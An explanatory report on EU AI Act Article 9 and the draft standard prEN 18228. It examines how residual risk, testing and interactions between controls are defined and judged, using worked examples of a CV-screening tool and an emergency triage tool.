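# Residual risk, testing and interactions between requirements: gaps in AI risk-management standards

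## High-risk AI rules, the standards behind them and the three gaps

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system could harm people, reducing the probability or severity of that harm, and judging whether the system is safe enough to use. Standards mostly describe the same sequence. The developer looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and estimates the risk each one carries. The developer then applies risk control measures, which range from a redesign to a printed warning, tests the system, and evaluates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after those measures. Developers get less guidance on three parts of this work: how to report the residual risk, what the tests must cover and measure, and how to treat measures that change one another's effect.

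The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It prohibits a few uses of AI, leaves most systems alone, and sets mandatory requirements for listed categories of high-risk AI systems, including recruitment tools and safety components of products. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that buys a screening tool and uses it on job applicants is a deployer and has fewer duties.

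### How EU product law divides the work

The AI Act follows a model that EU legislators have used for decades to regulate products. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), slides from a public webinar, counts 26 legal acts built on this model, including those on machinery, medical devices and toys. In each, the legislator writes essential requirements that set the level of protection a product must reach, and technical standards describe how a manufacturer can reach it.

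CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the three recognised bodies that write European standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and in May 2023 the European Commission formally asked them for standards to support the AI Act. A standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Its main attraction for companies is the presumption of conformity. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities must presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's questions and answers on AI standards describe this as a shift in the burden of proof. An authority that doubts such a system has to show that it does not comply, so the provider does not have to prove compliance from scratch.

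Before the presumption applies, the European Commission must check the completed standard against the law and submit its reference to the Official Journal. The Commission's revised standardisation request limits the presumption to those requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standards, or parts of them, cover. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the law. A provider may comply with the law without following the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance in full itself.

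A document that contains only recommendations cannot create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. One example is ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management. CEN-CENELEC adopted it without changes as *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), so it is a European standard in name, but following it creates no such presumption.

### Article 9 and its neighbours

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up, document and maintain a risk management system. This process runs throughout the AI system's life, before and after sale.

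Paragraph 2 breaks the process into four steps. First, the provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Second, it estimates and evaluates the risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Third, it evaluates further risks that emerge from post-market monitoring data, which it collects once the system is in use. Fourth, it adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks it has found. Paragraph 3 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

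Paragraph 4 requires the provider, when choosing its measures, to consider the effects and possible interactions of applying the Act's requirements together, to minimise risks more effectively and strike an appropriate balance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a list of guiding questions for recruitment tools, makes this practical with questions about whether the provider has identified interactions between risk management and the other requirements, and how it justifies the trade-offs.

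Paragraph 5 requires the measures to leave a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It also sets an order of preference among measures. The provider should eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

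Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system to identify the best measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and complies with the other requirements. The provider must complete the tests before the system goes on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often a failure may occur. Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets companies that already run a risk management process under another EU law, such as makers of medical devices, include these duties in that process.

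Six further articles contain the other requirements for high-risk systems:

- Article 10: the quality and governance of training, validation and testing data
- Article 11: technical documentation
- Article 12: record-keeping, through automatic logs
- Article 13: transparency, and information for deployers
- Article 14: human oversight
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 8 connects them to Article 9 by requiring a provider to take its risk management system into account when it complies with the rest. The connection also runs the other way, because several of these articles name particular risks. The Commission's slides point to biased data in Article 10, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's output in Article 14, and feedback loops in Article 15, in which a system that continues to learn takes in its own biased outputs. *Risk management in the Artificial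 Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the Commission's original proposal, reads the law as assuming that some risks will remain even when a provider complies with every requirement. The provider must deal with those remaining risks under Article 9.

### Two meanings of risk

Five documents recur in discussions of how to carry out these duties. They differ in legal standing and in how they define "risk".

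| Document | Kind | Status | Definition of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | International guidance for organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Published 2023; European adoption February 2024 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International requirements for an organisation's AI management system | Published 2023 | Effect of uncertainty |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary framework from the US standards agency | Version 1.0 published 2023 | Probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences, good or bad |
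| ISO 14971 | International requirements for makers of medical devices | Current edition 2019 | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
| prEN 18228 | European requirements and guidance for providers of AI systems | Draft, May 2026 | Probability of harm combined with its severity |

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This is the usual definition in EU product law, and the Commission's slides contrast it with the "effect of uncertainty" found in general management standards. That effect can be good or bad, so even selling more than forecast counts as a risk. The Act's definition covers only harms, which are always bad and are suffered by a particular person.

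For example, suppose an employer screens 10,000 applicants with a tool that wrongly rejects 200 of them because illness left gaps in their employment. The tool saves €300,000 in recruiters' time, while 1% of those 200 applicants sue and each claim costs the employer €20,000. Measured against the employer's objectives, the expected loss is €40,000 and the tool is well worth having. Under the AI Act's definition, the estimate starts with the applicants, each of whom has a 2% chance of unfairly losing a job opportunity. Neither the saving nor the small number of lawsuits changes that figure.

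An organisation can make the fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 provides for an assessment of how an AI system affects individuals and society, so the two approaches can lead to the same safeguards. But under a standard built on objectives, the weight given to harm to outsiders depends largely on the objectives the organisation chooses, whereas a product law is meant to remove that choice.

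### What the Joint Research Centre found

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has compared existing standards with the Act several times. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, examined the international standards that JTC 21 was then considering. They concluded that they partially covered the Act's requirements, and that planned European work would already address many of the remaining gaps. *AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for machine-readable risk documentation, cites the Centre's analysis in stating that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 are insufficient for the Act, and that ISO/IEC 23894 treats risk as an effect of uncertainty without relation to potential harm to individuals.

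At the Commission's webinar in May 2024, Josep Soler Garrido of the Centre listed where the two ISO/IEC documents diverge from the Act. Their objectives and terminology differ, including the definition of risk. They focus on the organisation and have little to do with the product. They offer much guidance and few requirements, and they leave technical gaps in covering various requirements of the Act. The first three problems concern the documents' basic design, so an extra annex would hardly fix them. JTC 21 seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

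The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief of October 2024, sets out what the new European standards should contain. On risk management, it calls for "strong assurance and documented evidence" that the provider has identified and addressed all relevant foreseeable risks. Providers should use tests with suitable processes, metrics and thresholds to show that their measures are effective. According to the brief, a standard need not prescribe particular measures for every AI system, but it should set clear requirements on processes and outcomes, along with the criteria and priorities that a provider must observe, for instance when it tests a measure. The standards as a set should also "explicitly capture the various interdependencies and trade-offs between requirements". The brief gives the views of Commission staff and does not bind the standards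 committee, but the Commission has to approve the finished standards.

### The draft standard on risk management

The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is meant to meet these expectations for Article 9. CEN and CENELEC circulated it in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment.

The draft's introduction and scope make clear that it deals with product safety. It is written for providers, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations". Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file, the set of records that the risk management process produces, from the medical-device standard ISO 14971. The general management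 standard ISO 31000, on which ISO/IEC 23894 is based, appears only in an informative annex.

The draft has twelve clauses. After scope, references and definitions they run as follows:

- Clause 4: requirements for the risk management system, including risk acceptability criteria, with separate processes for residual risk and for overall residual risk
- Clause 5: the risk management process and the AI system's life cycle
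- Clause 6: risk analysis
- Clause 7: risk evaluation
- Clause 8: testing, with headings for the test plan, real-world testing, and test monitoring and reporting
- Clause 9: risk control, including the order of preference among measures and the evaluation of residual risk
- Clause 10: evaluation of overall residual risk
- Clause 11: risk management review
- Clause 12: activities before and after the system reaches the market

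Annexes give examples of hazards and discuss fundamental rights and the evidence behind acceptability criteria, and one maps the draft to the AI Act. The standards bodies sell the full text and publish only the opening pages for free. The contents list shows which subjects the clauses cover, but not how much they require.

According to its scope, the document requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability "but does not specify ...". Two providers of similar recruitment tools could therefore both follow the standard and accept different rates of wrongful rejection, as long as each set its criteria in the required way.

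### Where the timetable stands

High-risk systems in the listed areas of use, such as recruitment, originally had to comply from August 2026, and systems built into products that already need third-party assessment a year later. In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre said it was crucial for the standards to appear well before August 2026, and reported that disagreements over new work items and their scope had already caused delays. The standards did not appear in time. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that the work was behind schedule and would probably be complete in 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). That October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up delivery of the main texts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

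Legislators then postponed the deadlines through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The listed uses now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before, and the second group has until August 2028, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

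The amending regulation does not change the wording of Article 9, but it may change where the article applies. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying when providers of AI in certain regulated products can be exempt from particular requirements, including those of Article 9, because the law covering the product already provides equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and those product laws.

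One standard, EN 18286:2026, has completed the whole route. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers the quality management system, the written policies and procedures that Article 17 requires providers to have. Article 17 lists risk management as one element of that system, but the Commission requested a separate standard for risk management under Article 9, and that standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft in December 2026. Providers preparing for December 2027 therefore have no cited standard for deciding whether their residual risk is acceptable.

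### The three gaps

A gap here means that the Act imposes a duty but a provider cannot find full instructions for carrying it out. The Joint Research Centre's brief identifies two of the three gaps, testing and interactions between requirements, as matters that the new standards needed to settle. It does not discuss residual risk, so the case for that gap rests on comparing Article 9 with the published scope of prEN 18228.

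Residual risk comes first because the final decision to release a system depends on it. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and overall, but it doesn't set an acceptable level or specify how the provider must report the result. The draft standard leaves the level to the provider's own criteria. A provider could therefore judge a risk "acceptable" based on a measured failure rate with a margin of error or on the opinion of people in a meeting, and someone who sees only the conclusion cannot tell which.

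Testing raises a similar difficulty earlier in the process. The Act requires metrics and thresholds to be fixed in advance and tied to the intended purpose. It does not specify which groups of people, kinds of input or conditions of use the tests must cover, or how sure the provider must be that a threshold has been met. The Centre accepted that a horizontal standard, one for all sectors and types of AI, may be unable to supply the numbers. It asked instead for rules on how to choose them and how to justify the choice.

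Article 9(4) of the Act requires providers to consider interactions, but it gives no method for finding them and no rule on which combinations of measures to test. An interaction exists when the effect of one risk control measure depends on whether another is present. For example, a recruitment tool might show recruiters an explanation of each score so that they can catch its mistakes. If the explanations are persuasive, recruiters may check less carefully, which weakens the human oversight that the provider counted as a separate safeguard. Testing the explanations and the recruiters separately would miss this effect.

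## What residual risk is, for one hazard and overall

Article 9(5) of the AI Act depends on residual risk, but the Act does not define the term. The usual definition, the risk that remains after risk control measures, comes from product safety and appears in ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). A complete statement of residual risk includes the harm, its severity, and its probability given how well the controls actually work.

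### What the term covers

Initial risk is the risk before any controls. A provider has to estimate initial and residual risk in the same way, or the difference between them won't show what the controls achieved. In its guidance on ISO 14971, ISO tells manufacturers to evaluate both by the same method and against the same criteria. India adopted this guidance unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023).

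Unknown risk is harder to separate from residual risk, because a provider can only estimate the risk from hazards it has found. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* calls a risk foreseeable if it has not yet occurred but someone can already identify it. It suggests that providers search harder for risks with greater potential impact. Hazards the search misses can still hurt people, but the residual-risk estimate excludes them until an incident or monitoring data reveals them, so a low estimate may result from either good controls or a poor search.

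The law also leaves out some known risks, because paragraph 3 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9* covers only those that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Read literally, the paragraph excludes all other risks, however serious. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that result, and a cautious provider would include such risks anyway.

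Residual risk is also different from uncertainty about its size. Suppose a provider tests a recruitment tool on 10,000 applications and finds 20 wrongful rejections. The estimated rate is 1 in 500, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 in 820 and 1 in 320. More testing would narrow that range without making the tool safer.

### From hazard to harm

A hazard can cause harm only when people, property or the environment are exposed to it. ISO 14971 calls such circumstances a "hazardous situation". In the guidance, the probability of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm.

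The guidance illustrates this with an insulated wire inside a medical device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off the wire (0.1), the user switches the device on (0.1) and then removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives P1, the probability that the user is exposed to a live wire, as 1 in 100,000. Once the user is exposed, the probability is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. One hazard therefore carries three risks, from 1 in a million for discomfort to 1 in 100 million for death. The multiplication is valid only if the events are independent. If damaged insulation makes the device malfunction, and users open the cover to see what is wrong, the true probability is higher.

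The same chain applies to software. An invented CV-screening tool, for example, handles 40,000 applications a year, each from a different person. The hazard is that its model has learned to treat an employment gap as a sign of poor performance. The hazardous situation arises when a qualified applicant gets too low a score because of a gap, which happens in 1 in 50 applications. In half of those cases, the recruiter accepts the score and the applicant unfairly loses the chance of a job. The initial risk is therefore 1 in 100, or 400 wrongful rejections a year.

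The guidance calls this a systematic fault, one that produces a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs arises. It differs from a worn-out part, which fails at random. The tool may mark down the same applicant every time and never make this mistake with an applicant who has no gap. The figure of 1 in 100 is therefore an average across the pool of applicants, not the chance that any one of them faces. If the employer starts advertising to people returning from long illness, the risk rises even though the software hasn't changed.

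According to the guidance, the probability of systematic faults is difficult to estimate, and manufacturers should concentrate on preventing them. AI providers can often estimate it better, because they can run a model on thousands of inputs and count its errors. The resulting error rate applies only to applicants like those in the test.

### The order of controls

Article 9(5) lists three types of measure, which the European Commission's slides call safety by design, protective measures and information for safety. For the screening tool, the provider might first retrain the model so that gaps count for less. It could then require a second recruiter to review low scores for applicants with gaps, and finally train recruiters to recognise the problem.

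| Controls in place | Qualified applicants scored too low | Share whom recruiters then reject | Wrongful rejections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| Retrained model | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Retrained model and second review | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| Retrained model, second review and training | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Retraining lowers P1, while the other two measures lower P2. If the provider has set a limit of 1 in 400, or 100 wrongful rejections a year, the tool passes only because of the last measure. If recruiters forget their training, wrongful rejections go back up to 120 a year and the tool fails. The medical-device guidance ranks the three types of measure by generally recognised effectiveness, with information last. Two tools with the same residual risk can therefore deserve different levels of trust, depending on which measures they rely on.

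Interpretations differ on whether the Act itself sets this order. The German technical association VDE, in its *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), reads Article 9 as setting no priority among measures and attributes the three-stage order to standards such as EN 18228. The Act's wording seems to favour the Commission's reading, at least for design and protective measures. Point (b) calls for controls on risks "that cannot be eliminated", so the provider must first have tried to eliminate them. Information is less clearly a last resort, because the provider must supply what Article 13 requires even when design has dealt with most of the risk.

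### Why the law asks for two judgements

*Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, an article from the British standards body BSI, explains that risk is judged for the whole system as well as for each hazard because several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly large one.

Another reason to judge the system as a whole is that the provider decides where one hazard ends and the next begins. A provider could list gaps caused by illness, childcare and unemployment as three hazards, each with its own limit of 100 wrongful rejections. If the tool then wrongly rejected 240 people, 80 under each heading, it would meet all three limits, and only a judgement on the whole system would catch the problem.

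Of the main standards, ISO 14971 develops the distinction furthest. After evaluating each residual risk, the manufacturer must evaluate the overall residual risk in relation to the benefits of the device's intended use. Its risk management plan must include the method and criteria for the overall evaluation, and these criteria may differ from those for individual risks. According to BSI, a manufacturer whose device fails the overall evaluation can add controls, modify the device or restrict its intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of these measures works, it must abandon development. Article 9(5) also covers both individual and overall residual risk but doesn't mention benefits.

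ISO/IEC 42001, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024), treats residual risk mainly as something for management to sign off. Designated managers approve the plan for treating AI risks and accept the risks that remain. The standard has no separate step for evaluating the combined effect of those remaining risks on the people exposed to one system.

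Under outcome MANAGE 1.4 of the NIST framework, set out in NIST's *Manage*, organisations should document negative residual risks to downstream acquirers and end users, defined as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The outcome includes no method for calculating the sum. The definition also fits the screening tool badly. It covers the employer as acquirer and the recruiter as end user, but not the applicant, who bears most of the risk. "Unmitigated" is also a poor description of the 80 rejections, since they remain after three measures. NIST is revising the framework.

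CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18228 evaluates the residual risk of each hazard separately from the overall residual risk, as ISO 14971 does. A note among its definitions says that verifying conformity includes checking that the overall residual risk is acceptable for both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Three months before the draft went out for comment, VDE wrote that the overall result is decisive and that a system may not go on the market if that result is unacceptable.

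### Three passes and a failure

Suppose the screening tool causes two other harms. Sometimes it infers a health condition from a CV and shows it to the recruiter. Very rarely, it reveals an application to the applicant's current employer, who then dismisses the applicant. The provider has set a limit for each harm and an overall limit of 100 harms a year. These limits are invented for illustration, and choosing real ones is a separate problem.

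| Harm | Rate after controls | Limit | Expected cases a year | Cases the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection | 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 | 80 | 100 |
| Health condition shown to recruiter | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 800 | 40 | 50 |
| Dismissal by present employer | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | – | 100 harms a year | 122 | 154 |

Each type of harm stays within its own limit, but the tool causes 122 harms a year in total, which exceeds the overall limit of 100. As the last column shows, the three individual limits together allow 154 harms, so meeting all of them does not guarantee that the total stays within 100.

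The result also depends on volume. With the same rates and 400,000 applications, the tool would still meet each individual limit but would cause 1,220 harms. A limit on the rate per application does not limit the number of harms per year, and the guidance on ISO 14971 lets manufacturers express probability per use, per device, per hour or within a population.

The overall limit could instead apply to the number of people harmed. If no one suffers more than one harm, that number is 122. If all 40 disclosures and both dismissals happen to people whom the tool also wrongly rejects, the number is 80 and the tool passes. For the number to fall to 100, at least 22 of the 42 disclosures and dismissals must happen to people already counted.

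Chance alone would not produce that much overlap. If the three harms were statistically independent, the expected number of people harmed would be:

40,000 × [1 − (1 − 1/500)(1 − 1/1,000)(1 − 1/20,000)] ≈ 121.9

However, a shared cause could expose the same applicant to several harms. For example, an applicant who mentions a long illness has a gap that lowers the score and a health condition the tool can infer. Multiplying or adding the three rates doesn't reveal this overlap, so the provider has to check which applicants suffered which harms.

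Counting the people harmed makes the tool look better when its harms fall on fewer people. Here those people are mostly ill, and some of them are harmed twice. Many would regard harm to 80 such people as worse than harm to 122 scattered ones, because it looks like discrimination. A provider that reports only one of the two numbers doesn't show how concentrated the harm is.

### Why different harms do not add up

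The total of 122 also gives a dismissal the same weight as a disclosure. The guidance published by the Bureau of Indian Standards rules out adding individual risks numerically because the probabilities relate to different harms and are not equally certain, and because the broad severity categories that manufacturers normally use cannot be combined.

Suppose the provider builds a second version of the tool that checks CVs against outside databases. It makes fewer mistakes about applicants but contacts more third parties. Each year it causes 60 wrongful rejections, 30 disclosures and 4 dismissals. These 94 harms are within every limit, including the overall one, even though twice as many people lose their jobs as with the first version.

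Which version is safer depends on how much worse a dismissal is than the other harms. If a wrongful rejection and a disclosure each have a weight of 1 and a dismissal has a weight of *w*, the first version scores 120 + 2*w* and the second 90 + 4*w*. The scores are equal at *w* = 15, so anyone who thinks a dismissal is more than 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection should prefer the first version, even though it causes 28 more harms and exceeds the overall limit.

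Severity scales do not supply the value of *w*. The five levels in the guidance's example, from negligible to catastrophic, rank harms but don't measure how far apart they are, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2. The example's probability bands are also coarse. The top band, "frequent", starts at 1 in 1,000, so it includes both wrongful rejections at 1 in 500 and disclosures at 1 in 1,000. Halving the number of wrongful rejections would leave them in the same cell of the risk matrix.

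When different hazardous situations lead to the same harm, the guidance allows the manufacturer to combine their probabilities. It recommends doing this with fault tree analysis, which uses a diagram to trace a harm back to all its possible causes. This would recombine the three types of employment gap. For different harms, the guidance offers several approaches, such as looking for clusters of borderline risks in a risk matrix, comparing similar products or asking independent experts. It doesn't recommend one over the others and ultimately relies on expert judgement. A manufacturer that has accepted an increase in one risk to reduce another, as in the second version of the tool, should explain why the trade-off is justified.

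### Hard cases for the definition

If a recruiter sees that an applicant has a health condition but still invites them to interview, the applicant may never learn of the disclosure. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so under that definition no harm has occurred. The 40 disclosures drop out of the table, the total falls to 82 and the tool passes. The AI Act, however, protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed defining harm as any adverse effect on any of the three, which would make the disclosure itself the harm. A provider can estimate the probability of this harm by counting disclosures, but its severity is harder to rate. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act gives no numeric thresholds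 for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy.

Small harms to many people can also add up to a serious one. Suppose the tool gives every applicant over 50 a slightly lower score. No single score looks wrong, and a reviewer would probably rate the harm to each person as negligible. But if there are 10,000 such applicants a year and each loses one percentage point of their chance of an interview, together they lose 100 interviews a year. Adding these to the 80 wrongful rejections already counted brings the total to 180, far over the tool's limit of 100. A reviewer could therefore record the same facts in a risk file as a negligible harm to 10,000 people or a serious harm to 100. Reviewers are more likely to record the serious harm if they compare age groups than if they review individual decisions.

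The probability of a rare, severe harm may be unknown. Suppose thieves could steal and publish the whole year's applications, including addresses and medical details. One engineer guesses that the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, and another guesses 1 in 100. With 40,000 people affected, these guesses add an average of 40 or 400 victims a year to the original 122, so the total is 162 or 522 depending on whose guess is used. The average is also misleading, because there would be no victims of the theft in nearly every year and 40,000 in the year it happened.

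For such cases, the medical-device guidance recommends leaving probability out and evaluating the risk on severity alone. The manufacturer should try to prevent the hazardous situation or stop it from leading to harm. If it can do neither, it should reduce the severity of the harm. The provider of the screening tool could do this by deleting applications after a month, so that a thief would find far fewer of them. If the probability of only one part of the chain is unknown, the guidance suggests setting that probability to 1. A provider that can estimate the chance of a theft, but not of what the thieves would do next, would assume that they misuse the data. This approach is sensible for deciding on controls, but it does not produce a figure that a provider can add to those for other risks, so any numerical total for the tool leaves out what may be the most important risk.

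### The data a combining method would need

Standards writers would need to know how often different harms fall on the same people before they could prescribe one way of combining risks. They can't work this out from separate failure rates, so providers would have to record all the harms linked to each application, in testing and in use. This would be slow because some harms are rare. A test with 10,000 applications would produce, on average, 20 wrongful rejections, 10 disclosures and 0.5 dismissals. Seeing about ten dismissals would take 200,000 applications, or five years of the tool's use, so evidence on overlap would probably have to come from several providers who record harms in the same way.

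Comparing the harms would also require evidence on how people weigh them, above all the people who might suffer them. Exact weights may be unnecessary. Choosing between the two versions of the screening tool only requires knowing whether applicants consider a dismissal more or less than 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. A standard could rely on their answers if most fall clearly on one side of that ratio. If the answers are spread across both sides, a single prescribed weight would conceal a real disagreement.

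Finally, someone would have to test the candidate methods against experience. The medical-device guidance already directs manufacturers to check, once a product is in use, whether their evaluation of overall residual risk matches what has happened on the market. Similar checks across many AI systems would show whether counts of harms, counts of people, weighted scores or expert panels best identified the systems that later caused serious problems. A simpler experiment could come first, in which several independent teams apply the same method to the same risk file to see how often they reach the same verdict.

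## When residual risk counts as acceptable

A provider that has estimated a system's residual risk still has to decide whether to release the system. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges this or by what criterion. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system, and an authority may later disagree.

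*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It adds that providers may want to consider their own risk appetite. These two standards can conflict, since a company may tolerate a risk to other people that those people would refuse.

Article 9(5) sets two separate tests. The provider must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be acceptable, so a provider could take every feasible step and still have a system too dangerous to sell.

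### Five criteria applied to one triage tool

An acceptability criterion is the rule by which someone judges a residual risk low enough. Law and engineering practice offer five main candidates:

- **As far as possible:** the provider adds measures until no further measure would reduce the risk, whatever the cost.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP):** the provider adds every measure except those whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.
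- **No worse than the system replaced:** the new system causes no more harm than the old practice did.
- **Benefit against risk:** the benefits of using the system outweigh the residual risk.
- **State of the art:** the provider does what its field currently accepts as good practice.

A hypothetical tool sorts emergency patients by urgency, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. The hospitals that want it see 100,000 patients a year. When nurses sort patients unaided, 20 patients a year suffer serious harm because the nurses miss some urgent cases. The tool misses more urgent cases than the nurses do, but it works faster, so fewer patients get worse while they wait.

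The provider can sell one of three versions. Version A is the basic tool. Version B adds a second model that checks the first, for €300,000 a year. Version C also gives every patient a longer examination, which costs another €12 million a year and slows the queue. Comparable tools perform about as well as version A, and no known measure would improve on version C.

| Version | Serious harms from missed urgent cases | Serious harms avoided by shorter waits | Net change from nurses alone |
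|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 20 | – | – |
| A | 30 | 8 | 2 more |
| B | 24 | 8 | 4 fewer |
| C | 23 | 2 | 1 more |

Each criterion gives a different set of verdicts:

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far as possible | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No worse than nurses at spotting urgent cases | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Benefit against risk | Fail | Pass | Fail |
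| State of the art | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The ALARP verdicts also assume that avoiding one serious harm is worth €1 million, and that a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the value of the harm avoided. The second model prevents six harms at €50,000 each, so the provider must add it. The longer examination costs €12 million and prevents only one missed-case harm. That cost is above the €10 million limit, so the provider may stop at version B. If the factor were fifteen, the limit would be €15 million, and cost alone would not justify stopping there.

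The comparison with nurses depends on which harms it includes. If it counts only missed urgent cases, every version does worse than the nurses. If it also counts harm from waiting, version B passes and the other two fail, the same result as weighing benefit against risk. A standard that adopted "no worse than the system replaced" would have to specify which harms to compare.

Version C passes three of the five tests even though it costs the most and leaves patients slightly worse off than nurses alone do. Of those three tests, only "as far as possible" rejects every other version.

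### The case against "as far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable. Their argument has four premises:

1. The phrase leaves no room for considering cost.
2. A provider can always add one more measure, so a rule that ignores cost never tells it when to stop.
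3. Providers have to stop somewhere and will stop at the state of the art, which is too vague to justify the choice.
4. Providers will weigh costs anyway, and will hide that they have done so.

They conclude that the rule would make the burden on providers unpredictable without making AI more trustworthy.

Most of their evidence comes from medical devices. The EU's medical-device regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but it defines this as reducing them without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio. The 2021 proposal copied the phrase without the definition. Under the medical-device definition, the triage provider would stop at version B, because moving to version C would prevent one harm but bring back six of the eight that shorter waits had prevented.

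The Commission had already rejected a looser reading in 2010, when it objected to the European edition of ISO 14971 because the standard treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. ISO then clarified that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the industry group for notified bodies, which certify devices, reported that the change created uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to conceal their economic analysis by keeping it in a separate document, but this does not show how many manufacturers did so. Companies also kept selling devices in Europe under the stricter reading, so "unworkable" seems too strong if it means that nobody could operate under the rule. The evidence better supports the claim that the rule did not specify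 where to stop reducing risk, so companies chose their own stopping points.

The vagueness of "state of the art" matters because assessors of medical devices now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that it is unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it. They expect AI companies to look to the largest developers, whose practice may change for commercial reasons. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepts to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If most sellers of triage tools dropped a safety check to save money, a tool without the check could still count as state of the art.

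### Which premises survive in the final Act

The final text replaces "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's amendments. Parliament also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant, and wanted providers to weigh their measures against the system's potential benefits. Article 9(5) omits these other proposals. Article 9 does keep other limits elsewhere, requiring only that measures be "appropriate and targeted" and covering only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.

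The premise about cost is now weaker, because the Commission has no record of reading the new phrase literally. But the ordinary meaning of "technically feasible" doesn't include cost either. Engineers can build version C, so on a literal reading the provider must build it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought Parliament's phrase would be workable only if other parts of Article 9 softened it, and the final text kept only some of those parts.

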